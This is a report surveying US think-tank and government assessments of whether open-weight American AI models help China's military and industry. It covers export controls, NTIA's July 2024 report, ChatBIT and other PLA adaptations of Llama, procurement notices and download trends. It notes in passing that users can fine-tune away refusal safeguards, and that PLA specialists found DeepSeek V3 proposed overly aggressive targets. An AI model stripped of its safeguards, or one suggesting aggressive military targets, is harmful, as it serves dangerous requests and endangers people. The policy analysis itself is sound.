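# US National-Security Think Tanks on Open-Weight AI and China

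## What are open weights, and why did security think tanks take them up?

An open-weight model, or open model, is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training that determine its output. Between 2023 and 2025, analysts at several American defence and foreign-policy think tanks asked whether US companies that publish their weights help China more than they help the United States. Meta had published the weights of its Llama models, and Google and Microsoft had released open models too, though not always their most advanced ones.

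### What a release involves

A language model turns input text into output text through a calculation that uses billions of numbers called weights. During training, the developer's computers process trillions of fragments of text, called tokens, and adjust the weights as they go. This takes a great deal of compute, the processing power that AI chips supply, but the finished weights are stored in files that are easy to copy.

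The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private. Customers send requests over the internet to machines that the developer or a partner controls, so the developer can watch for misuse and cut a customer off. The developer of an open model publishes the weights. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, counts a model as open if its weights are available, and treats openness beyond that as a matter of degree. Some developers also publish training data, code and documentation, while others publish little beyond the weights. CSET reserves "open source" for models whose licences meet the ten criteria for open-source software, which the licence of Meta's Llama 2 did not.

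The fullest official account of what follows from releasing a model's weights is *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy. After a release, anyone can customise the model, usually by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised dataset. This takes much less skill, money and compute than training a model from scratch. Users can fine-tune a model on text in a language it handles badly, but they can also fine-tune away the safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests, and then pass the altered copy on. They can also do their own inference (running the model to get answers) on their own hardware, without sending data to the developer. Hospitals and banks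 value that privacy, as would an army.

A developer that releases a model's weights also permanently loses control of them. Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, can take a model down, but people who already have the weights can keep sharing them elsewhere. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls. NTIA acknowledges that takedowns are somewhat easier to enforce for large or heavily used models, because these are more likely to run in commercial data centres that can be sent legal takedown requests. Such requests would have little effect on a data centre in China.

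### Why the chip controls made this a security question

In October 2022 the United States restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, said that China used such technology to build advanced weapons, to make military decisions, planning and logistics faster and more accurate, and to commit human rights abuses. The rules covered only chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed at which chips exchange data, so the chipmaker Nvidia complied by slowing the data exchange alone. *DeepSeek* (2025), Gregory Allen's testimony to the House science committee, described how Nvidia blew fuses in its A100 chips to produce a version it could legally sell in China. Former officials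 told Allen that the government understood the problem by December 2022. In October 2023 the bureau announced new limits that dropped the data-exchange measure, and it extended the licensing requirement to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. The announcement, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), this time named AI directly as the concern, citing its uses in electronic warfare, radar, signals intelligence and jamming.

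The chip export controls are meant to slow China's AI development by limiting the compute available for it, but a downloadable model has already been trained on someone else's chips. CSET pointed out that open models are often small and easy to use, and that fine-tuning one takes far less compute than the original training did, so the controls may hold China back less than Washington intended. Inference also needs chips, and NTIA noted that how much compute a user saves depends on how much inference the user has to do. An intelligence office with a few hundred analysts could run a downloaded model on modest hardware, but a company with a hundred million customers would need much more. The chip rules did not cover weights, and the export rule that did, the AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025, covered only some closed ones.

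### The institutions

CSET began with a grant of $55 million over five years from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, Open Philanthropy's record of the award, dates it to January 2019 and lists it under the funder's programme on risks from advanced AI. CSET's *Funding Policy* still lists Open Philanthropy as the only donor in its top band, above $10 million. Google's charitable arm is in the next band, Microsoft and Apple are much lower, and Nvidia is lower still, having given less than $15,000. Several of these donors have a commercial stake in the question of open weights, though not all on the same side. CSET says it does not advocate for policies, but its publications may include its researchers' own assessments of what would serve security.

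The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) develops national-security and defence policy and is funded by individuals, companies, foundations and governments. It takes no institutional positions, and its publications reflect only their authors' views. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) was founded in 1962 and has a similar mix of funders, according to its *Financial Information*. Its donor categories for fiscal year 2025, listed in *Our Donors*, include the US government and allied and partner governments. CSIS also discloses support for particular projects. Dahlgren (2024) acknowledges support from the Omidyar Network in *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, a CSIS brief on what open models could do for the Pentagon.

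RAND, which dates from 1948, is closer to government than the others. Its sponsors include US federal agencies, state and local governments, allied governments, foundations and private companies. It runs four research centres to assist the federal government. The Defense Department sponsors three of them, and the Department of Homeland Security sponsors the fourth.

Two other think tanks played a smaller part in the debate. The Jamestown Foundation, which William Geimer founded in 1984, publishes *China Brief* and draws on sources in their original languages. Individuals, foundations and corporations fund it. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD) began shortly after the September 2001 attacks and accepts no donations from foreign governments.

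It is usually wrong to attribute a view to a whole think tank, as in "CSIS thinks" or "RAND wants". Allen, who directs an AI centre at CSIS, opened his testimony by telling Congress that CSIS does not take policy positions and that the views were his own. Colleagues at the same institute can and do publish opposing conclusions.

### Why the experts disagreed

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI turned a specialist worry into a government inquiry. Section 4.6 required the Commerce Department to consult the public on "dual-use foundation models" with widely available weights and to report to the president within 270 days. The order's definition covered models that are trained on broad data, have at least tens of billions of parameters (roughly, weights), and perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, such as helping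 a non-expert build a biological weapon. NTIA, an agency within the department, opened the consultation on 21 February 2024 and received 332 comments, including submissions from CNAS and RAND.

In early 2024, before NTIA had reported, CSET analyzed what might happen if the government left open models unregulated, given the AI of the time. It listed benefits, risks and ambiguous effects for each of five priorities: research and innovation, national security and international competition, visibility and oversight, safety and security, and a balanced distribution of power in industry. Most of the effects were hard to measure. CSET argued that people disagree about open models because, when faced with uncertainty, they emphasize the benefits or risks tied to the issue they care about most.

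The national-security list has six entries. Among the benefits, the United States may gain more from open innovation than its adversaries do and have more influence over international norms, because much of the open-source software world and many of the organisations that do open AI research are in the United States and allied countries. An open ecosystem with American backing may also give all states a common, more transparent baseline for assessing the technology, which could help them cooperate on AI policy and security.

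One risk CSET identified is that nobody can recall or contain a model once it is open, and adversaries can use and adapt whatever Meta and others release. The other risk is to the chip controls. CSET added that when a model has both civilian and military uses and anyone can alter it, there are few outward signs of whether or how it is valuable to an adversary. Later assessments repeatedly ran into the same difficulty.

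The entries CSET listed as ambiguous have held up best. CSET noted that foreign developers such as DeepSeek in China, TII in the United Arab Emirates and Mistral in France were already releasing capable open models. It could not tell how much American releases were helping such countries build their own open ecosystems. It was also unclear whether armed forces and intelligence agencies, American or otherwise, would trust open models with sensitive work. They might prefer to partner with the developer of a closed model and have more say over how it was trained.

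None of the six is a measurement, so analysts can read the same list differently. One who expects the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, to use whatever is cheap and available will see a warning, while one who expects the PLA to distrust any model whose training it did not control will be less concerned. People who share a priority also disagree. Some who put safety first fear that malicious users will strip out safeguards, and others want as many outsiders as possible looking for flaws. Enthusiasts for innovation may expect open models to widen access to research, or may doubt that most researchers have the data and chips to take advantage. Some who favour opening today's models would oppose opening much stronger future ones. CSET also warned against counting entries, because a longer list of risks does not mean greater overall risk.

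CSET mostly recommended more research. It wanted NTIA and the standards agency NIST to study how much open models help adversaries keep pace in AI research, and then whether keeping pace creates a national-security problem. Many later papers treated those two questions as one. CSET also told policymakers not to assume that open models would always trail closed ones by a wide margin.

### The Commerce Department's answer

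In its report of 30 July 2024, NTIA judged open models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add beyond what closed models and other existing technology already pose. By that test, a danger that closed models pose equally is not a reason to restrict open ones.

NTIA's chapter on foreign affairs, *Geopolitical Considerations*, treats the danger as serious. Many US open models were better than most closed models from other countries. Developers in "countries of concern" could learn from their design, or use them and spend the money saved on training on products, marketing or other technology. CNAS had told the agency that leading Chinese laboratories were using the architecture and methods of Meta's Llama to train their own models, with similar performance. Open models suit military use because they are cheap and run where network connections are poor, and their developers cannot see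 who is using them or for what. NTIA concluded that open releases might let such countries avoid some of the effect of the chip controls.

The chapter weighed this against the prospect that other countries would build on American models instead of a competitor's, and that openness would strengthen ties with allies who favour it, including South Korea, France and Poland. OpenAI had commented that it disrupted state-linked hackers who were using its closed models, and argued that it could not have done so had the weights been public. But NTIA observed that the hackers had chosen closed models even though open ones were available. It wrote that how much open models add to a rival's military and intelligence research "is unknown".

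NTIA found too little evidence to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be, and it recommended that the government not immediately restrict weights. A ban would cut off research that could settle the question and might push talent and investment abroad. It would also achieve little if other countries able to build such models kept releasing them. In its comment, RAND had similarly advised anyone considering controls to ask which foreign actors could re-create equally capable models.

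NTIA proposed monitoring instead of restrictions. The government would collect evidence on what open and closed models can do, compare it with thresholds for particular risks, and act if a threshold was crossed. Its options would range from allowing access only through hosted services to banning distribution entirely. It would also track the "policymaking runway", the time between a leading closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it, so tests of closed models would give early warning about open ones. The government said it did not yet have the capacity to monitor many of the risks this way.

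NTIA partly conceded a weakness in its plan. Evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after someone had built or released a model with the dangerous ability. Because a release is permanent, a restriction can work only during the runway, before an open model catches up, and the government can use that time only if it is already measuring the runway. A restriction also doesn't help if the open model that catches up is foreign, so NTIA treated the value of any restriction as depending largely on agreement with other countries.

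Most of the main assessments answered a particular event.

| Date | Assessment | What it answered |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | CSET's analysis under five priorities | The executive order of October 2023 |
| 2024 | Comments to NTIA from CNAS, RAND and others | NTIA's request for comment, February 2024 |
| 30 July 2024 | NTIA's report to the president | The executive order of October 2023 |
| 19 August 2024 | Dahlgren's brief for CSIS | Proposals to limit the release of open models |
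| 7 March 2025 | Allen's report for CSIS on DeepSeek and export controls | DeepSeek's release of its R1 model, 20 January 2025 |
| 8 April 2025 | Allen's testimony to the House science committee | The committee's hearing on DeepSeek |

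## How much do open American models help China's military and industry?

The dispute is over uplift, meaning what China can do with US open models beyond what it could do without them. Withers (2024), writing for CNAS, described possible sources of uplift in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, a submission to a Commerce Department inquiry. A Chinese user of an American open model avoids both the cost of training it and the chip controls. The user can also fine-tune the model on data that only the Chinese state holds, and copy its design. Withers thought China would in some ways gain more from American releases than the United States would. A country whose own models are weaker has more to gain from a model that anyone can download.

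### What a download saves

Training a language model takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. This is a rule of thumb. Passing one token forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working backwards to find how each weight should change takes about four more. Meta trained Llama 13B, which has 13 billion parameters, on 1 trillion tokens:

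6 × 13 billion × 1 trillion ≈ 7.8 × 10²² operations

Suppose a Chinese laboratory downloads the model and fine-tunes it on 20 million tokens, which is what 100,000 dialogues would come to at 200 tokens each:

6 × 13 billion × 20 million ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations

The second figure is a fifty-thousandth of the first. A single chip that sustained 10¹⁴ operations a second would take about 25 years to do Meta's job and a little over four hours to do the laboratory's. Chip controls can make a job the size of Meta's slow and expensive, but they can do almost nothing to hinder one the size of the laboratory's.

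Inference still requires chips. It uses only the forward pass, so it takes about two operations per parameter for each token. Llama 13B would have to process about 3 trillion tokens before running it had used as much compute as training it. Three hundred analysts using 100,000 tokens a day each would take about 270 years to reach that total, while a consumer service with 100 million daily users at 1,000 tokens each would take a month. When DeepSeek's app became popular in January 2025, the service suffered outages and the company stopped accepting new users. DeepSeek blamed cyberattacks, but Allen, in CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, thought it far more likely that the company lacked the computing capacity to serve everyone.

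Withers's point about private data, which he illustrated with hacking, is harder to quantify. AI models write code well partly because developers train them on large, carefully chosen collections of code, but few working exploits, or records of how people developed them, are public. A state with its own hackers has plenty of both. It could fine-tune an open model on them without showing them to an American company, so a model that is not quite useful to an amateur might be dangerous in the state's hands. There are signs of Chinese interest in this method. Haver (2025), in *Artificial Eyes*, a study for the security company Recorded Future, found a December 2024 patent application in which a state-owned defence institute proposed training a military model on human, signals and satellite intelligence. But she also found PLA researchers complaining that they had too little suitable data and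 that it was difficult to train models on state secrets.

A laboratory that copies an open model's design, rather than using its weights, still has to train its own model. Withers noted that Chinese laboratories copied Llama's design, and Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* reports that many of them started with it. Copying saved them work, because a laboratory that starts from a proven design can skip many of the experiments that precede a final training run. DeepSeek's widely quoted figure of $5.6 million for its V3 model covers only the final run and, as Allen pointed out, leaves out the hundreds of experiments before it. Withers thought such design knowledge could matter for longer than any particular set of weights. Controls on weights would stop only some of this knowledge from spreading, since Meta also described Llama's design in a research paper.

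He thought the benefit was limited because a given model becomes less valuable to China as developers release stronger ones, and because easy access to American models might lead Chinese developers to neglect their own. Because of this possible neglect, he was open to letting China have models about as capable as its own, while discouraging the release of the most advanced ones.

### What Chinese researchers built on Llama

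On 1 November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the PLA had built a military chatbot, ChatBIT, on a Llama model. The same day the Jamestown Foundation published *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung 2024), which described ChatBIT and several similar projects. A common technique was low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds a small set of new weights to the downloaded model and trains only those.

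Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition*, explain how they made ChatBIT. Two of the six authors worked at the Academy of Military Sciences, the PLA's leading research institute, and the other four at civilian universities. They wanted a model that could answer questions about open-source military intelligence, and they thought existing models invented facts too often. They collected about 100,000 dialogue records online and fine-tuned Llama 13B on them. Because these records were public, ChatBIT is not an example of the private-data advantage that worried Withers.

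They then compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B, a general-purpose chatbot that other developers had also built from Llama 13B, using BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how much an answer's wording overlaps with that of a reference answer. ChatBIT led by 2.4 points on BLEU and by between 1.6 and 3.2 points on three versions of ROUGE. These margins are small on scales that normally run to 100, and a model fine-tuned on military dialogue ought to match the wording of a military reference text more closely than a general chatbot does. An answer can also share most of its words with the reference and still get the important fact wrong. Zhang and colleagues concluded that ChatBIT gave more accurate and reliable information, but none of the four scores measures how often a model invents facts, which was the problem they had set out to solve.

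Cheung was more impressed. He described two questions from the paper, one on the US Army Research Laboratory and one on a method of rating weapons, where ChatBIT answered well and Vicuna gave a wrong or shallow answer. He also reported the researchers' view that the model was ready for use in military question-answering and operational support, though two examples and four overlap scores are weak evidence for that.

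Accounts differ on which Llama this was, but it was much more likely the first Llama than Llama 2. RSIS's *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025), a commentary from a school of international studies in Singapore, identifies the base model as Llama 2. Cheung also links it to Llama 2, but he then cites the research paper and the trillion training tokens of the first Llama, released in early 2023. Zhang and colleagues write "LLaMA-13B", without a "2" and with the capitalization Meta used for the first generation.

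Cheung's other military cases come from state arms companies. Researchers at AVIC, the main state aircraft maker, used Llama 2 to help a simulated aircraft jam enemy radar. The language model chose the overall jamming settings, while a second program, trained by trial and error, made the moment-to-moment adjustments. Adding the language model raised the strategy's score in the simulator by about 25 to 31 percent. That score depends on how well the researchers modelled the radar, and it doesn't measure the aircraft's chance of surviving a missile. At NORINCO, a weapons manufacturer under US sanctions, researchers worked on using Llama 2 to direct the simulated forces that troops train against. Cheung thought this could make exercises more realistic, but he gave no test results.

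The policing work was at an even earlier stage. Chinese security researchers suggested that Llama-based models could summarise reports, classify incidents and help police decide where to send officers first. A study of the police in Yueqing, a city in Zhejiang province, explored the idea.

These papers show that people working for the PLA and its suppliers downloaded American weights and adapted them, although Meta's licence forbade military use. They don't show that any unit used the results. Haver, who examined PLA articles, patents and purchasing records as well as papers, judged it very likely that the PLA and the defence industry had built intelligence tools on both foreign and Chinese models, including Meta's. She did not test the developers' technical claims, and warned that anyone building or selling such tools has a reason to exaggerate. She was also unsure how far the PLA would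 use them. Open publications could also understate the PLA's capabilities, because a military with a very effective system would have good reason not to publish it.

### Whether a Chinese model would have done

The news about ChatBIT prompted calls in Congress for controls on weights, and two early replies questioned whether the case supported them. The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, called Llama 13B "not particularly powerful" in a commentary and pointed out that DeepSeek-V2.5, a Chinese model, already rivalled the much larger Llama 3 70B on most benchmarks. Just Security's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* described the first Llama as "ancient by AI standards" and said that China had many models of its own that matched or beat American ones.

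The compute example supports them. According to a Financial Times report that Allen cites, High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns DeepSeek, had more than 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips by mid-2022. If each chip had sustained 10¹⁴ operations a second, High-Flyer could in principle have trained Llama 13B in about a day. The download gave Zhang and colleagues a model that they probably could not have trained themselves, but China could have made one without it. The PLA was also already seeking Chinese models. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), which covers a congressional investigation, mentions an October 2024 notice seeking models from the Chinese developer Zhipu for a military office network, a month before the ChatBIT story.

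The two replies disagreed about the future. The Just Security reply warned that restrictions would hand the market to China. The Foundation for American Innovation's commentary argued that releasing a much more capable model, one that would be really useful for cyberattacks or biological weapons, would let China "leap-frog to the state of the art overnight". It predicted that the chip controls would widen the American lead, so each future release would help China more.

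DeepSeek released R1 less than three months later. Allen judged DeepSeek's models broadly comparable to the best American ones of mid-2024, and gave OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet as examples (o1 first appeared that September). He rejected the idea that the results were propaganda, because American researchers had already reproduced some of them. US companies had found some of DeepSeek's methods earlier and kept them to themselves, while others were new. If China was only about half a year behind the best closed models, an American open model would have to be better than DeepSeek's to add much to China's abilities, and most of the strongest American models were closed.

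Allen also thought DeepSeek had help from those closed models through distillation, in which a developer sends a strong model a large number of questions and trains another model on the answers. OpenAI had said it was reviewing signs of this, and Allen found the evidence "quite strong" because early DeepSeek models, when asked what they were, often answered that they were ChatGPT. That answer suggests that ChatGPT's output had got into the training data. It is weaker evidence of deliberate distillation, since people have posted a great deal of ChatGPT text online and a developer who collects web pages will pick some up. Just Security reported that Alibaba's Qwen had similarly told users it was Anthropic's Claude.

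Later evidence supports the same conclusion. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, which found military researchers training domestic systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. In a joint November report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China concluded that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models". Their conclusion goes further than that of Allen, who had warned policymakers against treating DeepSeek's achievements as mere theft.

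Keeping a model's weights private does not stop this kind of distillation, though the developer can watch for it and block accounts. Allen noted that more advanced forms need access to a model's internals, which open release would give a rival.

### What the PLA and Chinese industry use now

By 2026 analysts were paying more attention to China's own models. *Red Lines* (Remler 2026), a CNAS report on the dangers of advanced Chinese AI, finds that the PLA is increasingly adopting models from Alibaba and DeepSeek, and that some units are starting to use them for intelligence work. Remler's main evidence is CSET's research on military purchasing. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by two of the CSET researchers, McFaul and Bresnick, draws on thousands of PLA procurement documents from three years. The notices that McFaul, Bresnick and IANS describe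 are quite specific.

| Date | What the PLA asked for | Models named | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Models for a military office network | Zhipu's GLM | IANS |
| March 2025 | A training range for cyber operations, including attack | DeepSeek and others | McFaul and Bresnick |
| May 2025 | Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips for electromagnetic and infrared modelling | DeepSeek-70B, Qwen-32B | McFaul and Bresnick |
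| August 2025 | Translation, flight-path analysis and image comparison | DeepSeek | McFaul and Bresnick |
| January 2026 | Servers for a command system | DeepSeek, Qwen | IANS |

A procurement notice shows what a unit wanted to buy, so it is better evidence of demand than a research paper, but it isn't evidence of use. The congressional investigators did not identify a live operation where the PLA used DeepSeek. The numbers are also small. In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, Cheung and Lau (2025) found dozens of documents naming DeepSeek over six months, on a platform that posts around 25,000 notices a day. A Reuters article in BusinessWorld counted a dozen tenders referring to DeepSeek and one referring to Qwen, and Reuters could not verify all the tenders Jamestown had seen.

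The preference for Chinese models is partly political. Remler notes that Chinese military commentators argued in 2023 that Western models carry Western political values and could subtly influence their users. According to Cheung and Lau, PLA writers praise DeepSeek because it can run on Huawei's chips and reduces dependence on foreign suppliers. In early 2024, CSET asked whether armed forces would trust open models that they had no part in training. The purchasing records suggest that the PLA mostly doesn't trust American models, at least where a domestic model is good enough.

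Some of these models are only loosely "Chinese", though. McFaul and Bresnick stress that DeepSeek and others trained on American-designed chips and reportedly distilled American models. The May 2025 notice may involve American weights too. "DeepSeek-70B" usually refers to a model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.3 on R1's outputs. If the laboratory meant that model, it was asking for a Llama model with a Chinese name, and a count of tenders by brand name would not include the notice under Llama.

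Remler judged the models moderately useful to the PLA. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of fixing faults in software, leading Chinese models scored about 50 percent in early 2026, compared with more than 55 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has models solve problems through a computer's command line, Zhipu's GLM-5 scored 56.2 percent, ahead of GPT-5.2 at 54 and behind Claude at 65. He considered the Chinese models good enough for selective use in intelligence analysis and planning. They are less suited to weapons, which have little power to spare for computing, move too fast to wait for an answer over a network, and have to work through jamming. Software tests are only loose evidence of how well a model would do analysis and planning, and Remler accepted that only classified sources could show fully how the PLA uses these systems.

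Cheung and Lau cite PLA specialists who considered DeepSeek's R1 too large for small autonomous vehicles. These specialists recommended V3 as a more compact alternative, though R1 is built on V3 and is the same size. They also found that V3 sometimes proposed overly aggressive targets. Police forces mostly used DeepSeek to draft documents.

The evidence on industry also concerns Chinese models, and it shows adoption but doesn't measure any increase in output. Remler reports that more than 20 of the largest state-owned industrial companies, including the oil company Sinopec, began integrating R1 within weeks of its release. A senior engineer at AVIC's Shenyang design institute, who had worked on the J-15 and J-35 fighters, said his team was using DeepSeek in aeronautical research. Remler also says software tests suggest that Chinese models can handle roughly three-quarters of software engineering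 tasks, but this seems inconsistent with the 50 percent he reports earlier for the same test.

American open models probably helped Chinese industry more in 2023, when many Chinese laboratories were building on Llama, than they do now. In *Two Loops*, a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, Luong (2026) credits China's own open ecosystem with keeping its developers close to the frontier despite their shortage of compute. Chinese laboratories now publish weights and code for one another to build on, so a Chinese firm can get a strong free model to fine-tune from a Chinese laboratory.

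## What does the United States gain from open models?

If Chinese developers can now get strong free models at home, an American release gives them less than before. Whether a release is worth making still depends on what Americans get from it. Dahlgren looked for benefits in defence in his August 2024 brief for CSIS. California was then considering SB 1047, a bill that could have limited the release of open models, and he thought people were debating such limits without considering their effect on the Pentagon's suppliers.

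### Defence

The American military already relies on open-source software. Systems derived from Linux run Army smartphones, Navy warships and missile-warning satellites. Dahlgren expected open models to benefit the Pentagon in similar ways, by giving it more suppliers, competition to maintain AI systems, secure local operation, and tools for specialised jobs.

Training a large model is so expensive that a few companies could end up controlling the industry. The Pentagon has had this problem before in shipbuilding and aerospace, where Dahlgren notes that mergers coincided with slower purchasing and lower capacity. With an open model, a small company can build a military product without training its own model or renting one from a larger competitor. Dahlgren concedes that well-funded developers have made many of the best open models, so open release probably increases the number of companies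 adapting models more than the number training them.

He emphasized maintenance more. A model in a military system may need retuning as conditions change, sometimes on government data. Open weights let several contractors compete for that work, which only the developer can do if it keeps the weights private.

Dahlgren compares this with the Army's purchase of its Future Long-Range Assault Aircraft, a programme worth nearly $70 billion. The Army rejected a bid $3.6 billion lower because, he says, it did not fully meet the requirements for an open, modular design. The winner offered full access to the technical data other firms would need to maintain the aircraft. The military had learned from earlier purchases that it struggles to maintain equipment affordably without such data. Dahlgren thinks weights play the same role in AI software.

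The comparison is a good argument for the Pentagon having the weights, but a weaker one for publishing them. The aircraft's maker gives its technical data to the Army without publishing it, and a closed developer could in principle license its weights on similar terms. Dahlgren thought closed developers were unlikely to let other vendors modify their weights. He added that the Pentagon might have to certify both the model's developer and the company that built the application. Open alternatives would help the Pentagon bargain over such terms even if it ended up buying a closed model.

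A contractor can also learn less from a model's weights than from an aircraft's technical data. Withers pointed out that people cannot read weights as they read code, and that anyone working without records of the training data is at a disadvantage to the original developer.

The security benefit comes mainly from running a model on the Pentagon's own machines, where a contractor can add classified information. The Pentagon also doesn't have to certify the developer before using the model in isolation. Dahlgren hoped that outside researchers would find flaws, as they do in open-source software. Withers was more doubtful, because isolating a bug or backdoor in a large neural network is impractical. He accepted that access to weights seems to help researchers discover particularly strong attacks.

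Finally, open models can serve needs that large AI companies neglect, such as document search, which is Dahlgren's example. An embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so an analyst can find relevant reports even when their wording differs from the query. Open models held most of the top places in performance rankings for this task in 2024.

Dahlgren called his evidence preliminary. He asked the Pentagon to compare open and closed models on actual tasks, and to collect data on where it used open models, how many new suppliers relied on them, and how they affected costs. He did not estimate the savings. The $3.6 billion indicates how much more the Army would pay for a better-documented aircraft and can't be used to value open weights.

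### Research

The evidence on research is better. In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, a CSET study, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) examined what researchers do with weights that they could not do through a developer's service. They chose eight families of open models, including Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, OpenAI's old GPT-2, Mistral's models and two generations of Alibaba's Qwen. For each family, they took up to 100 of the most-cited papers that named that family in the title or abstract. Of roughly 550 papers published between 2019 and 2024, 258 used a model in a way that required its weights (242 after removing duplicates). The study sorted these uses into seven types.

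| Use | What the researchers did | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trained the model further for a particular task or field | 67% |
| Examination | Studied the model's internal workings | 27% |
| Compression | Shrank the model so that it would run on less hardware | 27% |
| Modification | Altered it in other ways, such as extending the length of text it could handle | 16% |
| Continued pretraining | Added general knowledge from large amounts of text | 8% |
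| Combination | Merged models, or joined a language model to an image model | 8% |
| Hardware benchmarking | Measured how models ran on different machines | 1% |

Many papers did several of these things. For comparison, Miller and colleagues reviewed about 200 papers on closed models and found 137 that used one. In 129 of those, researchers prompted the model and studied its answers. In the other eight, found in a separate search, they fine-tuned a model through OpenAI's service. That service limited uploads to 512 megabytes, half the limit at the start of the study, and did not show users what was changing inside the model.

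One of the most influential papers in the sample came from university researchers who modified GPT-2 in 2022. They found a way for a model to handle long texts with less memory and computation, and at least seven of the other papers used their method. The method helps anyone who trains or runs a language model, in any country.

Universities contributed to 87 percent of the papers and companies to 50 percent. Miller and colleagues thought open models were especially useful to universities, which have skilled people but often can't afford to train a large model. They warned that universities publish more than companies do, so the sample probably exaggerates the universities' share.

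Authors at American organisations contributed to 65 percent of the papers and authors at Chinese organisations to 38 percent. Papers with only American authors made up 37 percent of the total, those with only Chinese authors 18 percent, and US-China collaborations 12 percent. But Miller and colleagues noted that this pattern matches AI research in general, and that their sample was mostly in English. The United States may gain more in total because it has more researchers, but the study doesn't show that an American researcher gains more than a Chinese one. About 63 percent of the 258 entries involved American model families, so American releases probably also supported a good deal of Chinese research.

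### Influence abroad

The RAND paper *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (Daniels and Dohmen, 2026) argues that the two countries are increasingly competing to influence the global AI ecosystem, and that security is only one part of the rivalry. It describes open models as an important source of soft power, meaning influence through attraction rather than force. Both governments' AI action plans call for open models, which the paper regards as a change of direction for the United States. It argues for stronger American support for open models to counter the influence that China hopes to gain by spreading its technology.

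Daniels had already argued in *Foreign Affairs* in July 2025 that China was using cheap open models to expand its influence, particularly in developing countries, according to the Atlantic Council's *Daniels publishes article on China’s soft power strategy in AI* (2025). CEPA's *Why China's Open Source Message Wins* explains that a country that adopts a closed American model pays for someone else's computing power, often in another jurisdiction, and accepts that Washington can change the terms of access. The same country could instead download a Chinese open model, adapt it to local languages and run it with much more autonomy.

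This autonomy also limits the influence a supplier gains, since neither Beijing nor the developer can switch off a copy that someone has already downloaded. The supplier's influence has to come through other things users adopt along with the model. Stanford HAI notes that Singapore's national AI programme chose Qwen3 as the base for its main language model, which may bring Alibaba's cloud business more customers across Southeast Asia, and that Huawei sells DeepSeek's models as part of its cloud services in South Africa. Chinese content rules may also affect how a model answers political questions, though Stanford HAI says users can remove such restrictions fairly easily. Carnegie Endowment's *The Other AI Race* (2025) predicts more broadly that AI will reshape policing, education, healthcare and legal services, and give great power to the countries that supply it.

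American developers began with a large lead, accounting for more than 60 percent of downloads on Hugging Face at the end of 2022, according to The Decoder's *China wins the open model race*. Stanford HAI reports that Chinese developers slightly overtook them between August 2024 and August 2025, with 17.1 percent of downloads against 15.8 percent. In September 2025, Qwen passed Llama as the most-downloaded family of language models.

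*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models. In March 2025 the American models had 177 million cumulative downloads and the Chinese models had 97 million. A year later the Chinese models had passed them, with 1.15 billion downloads to 723 million. By February 2026, 70 percent of new models adapted from an existing one were based on a Chinese model. Hugging Face (2026) reported that Chinese models made up 41 percent of its downloads over the past year.

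Usage figures are also available from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. In January 2026, Chinese models processed 72.7 percent of the tokens that Lambert and Brand counted, up from 2.8 percent 14 months earlier. Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) gives a much lower share, nearly 30 percent in late 2025. Lambert and Brand counted only the ten most-used open models each month, while Takshashila's figure apparently includes traffic to closed models.

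Downloads are a poor guide to influence. About three-quarters of the downloads Lambert and Brand counted were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and automated testing systems download small models repeatedly. A company that downloads a model once and uses it to serve millions of people may count only once. Some large American models did very well for their size. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super reached 17 to 20 times the benchmark for their class, while DeepSeek V3.2 fell short of its own. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* reports that Llama was still the most common base for national AI projects at the end of 2025. A government that builds its national model on Llama probably matters more to American influence than thousands of automated downloads.

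### How the best open models compare

In December 2025, the best American open model ranked below 22 releases from five Chinese laboratories on Chatbot Arena, according to Stanford HAI. Chatbot Arena has people compare answers without knowing which models wrote them.

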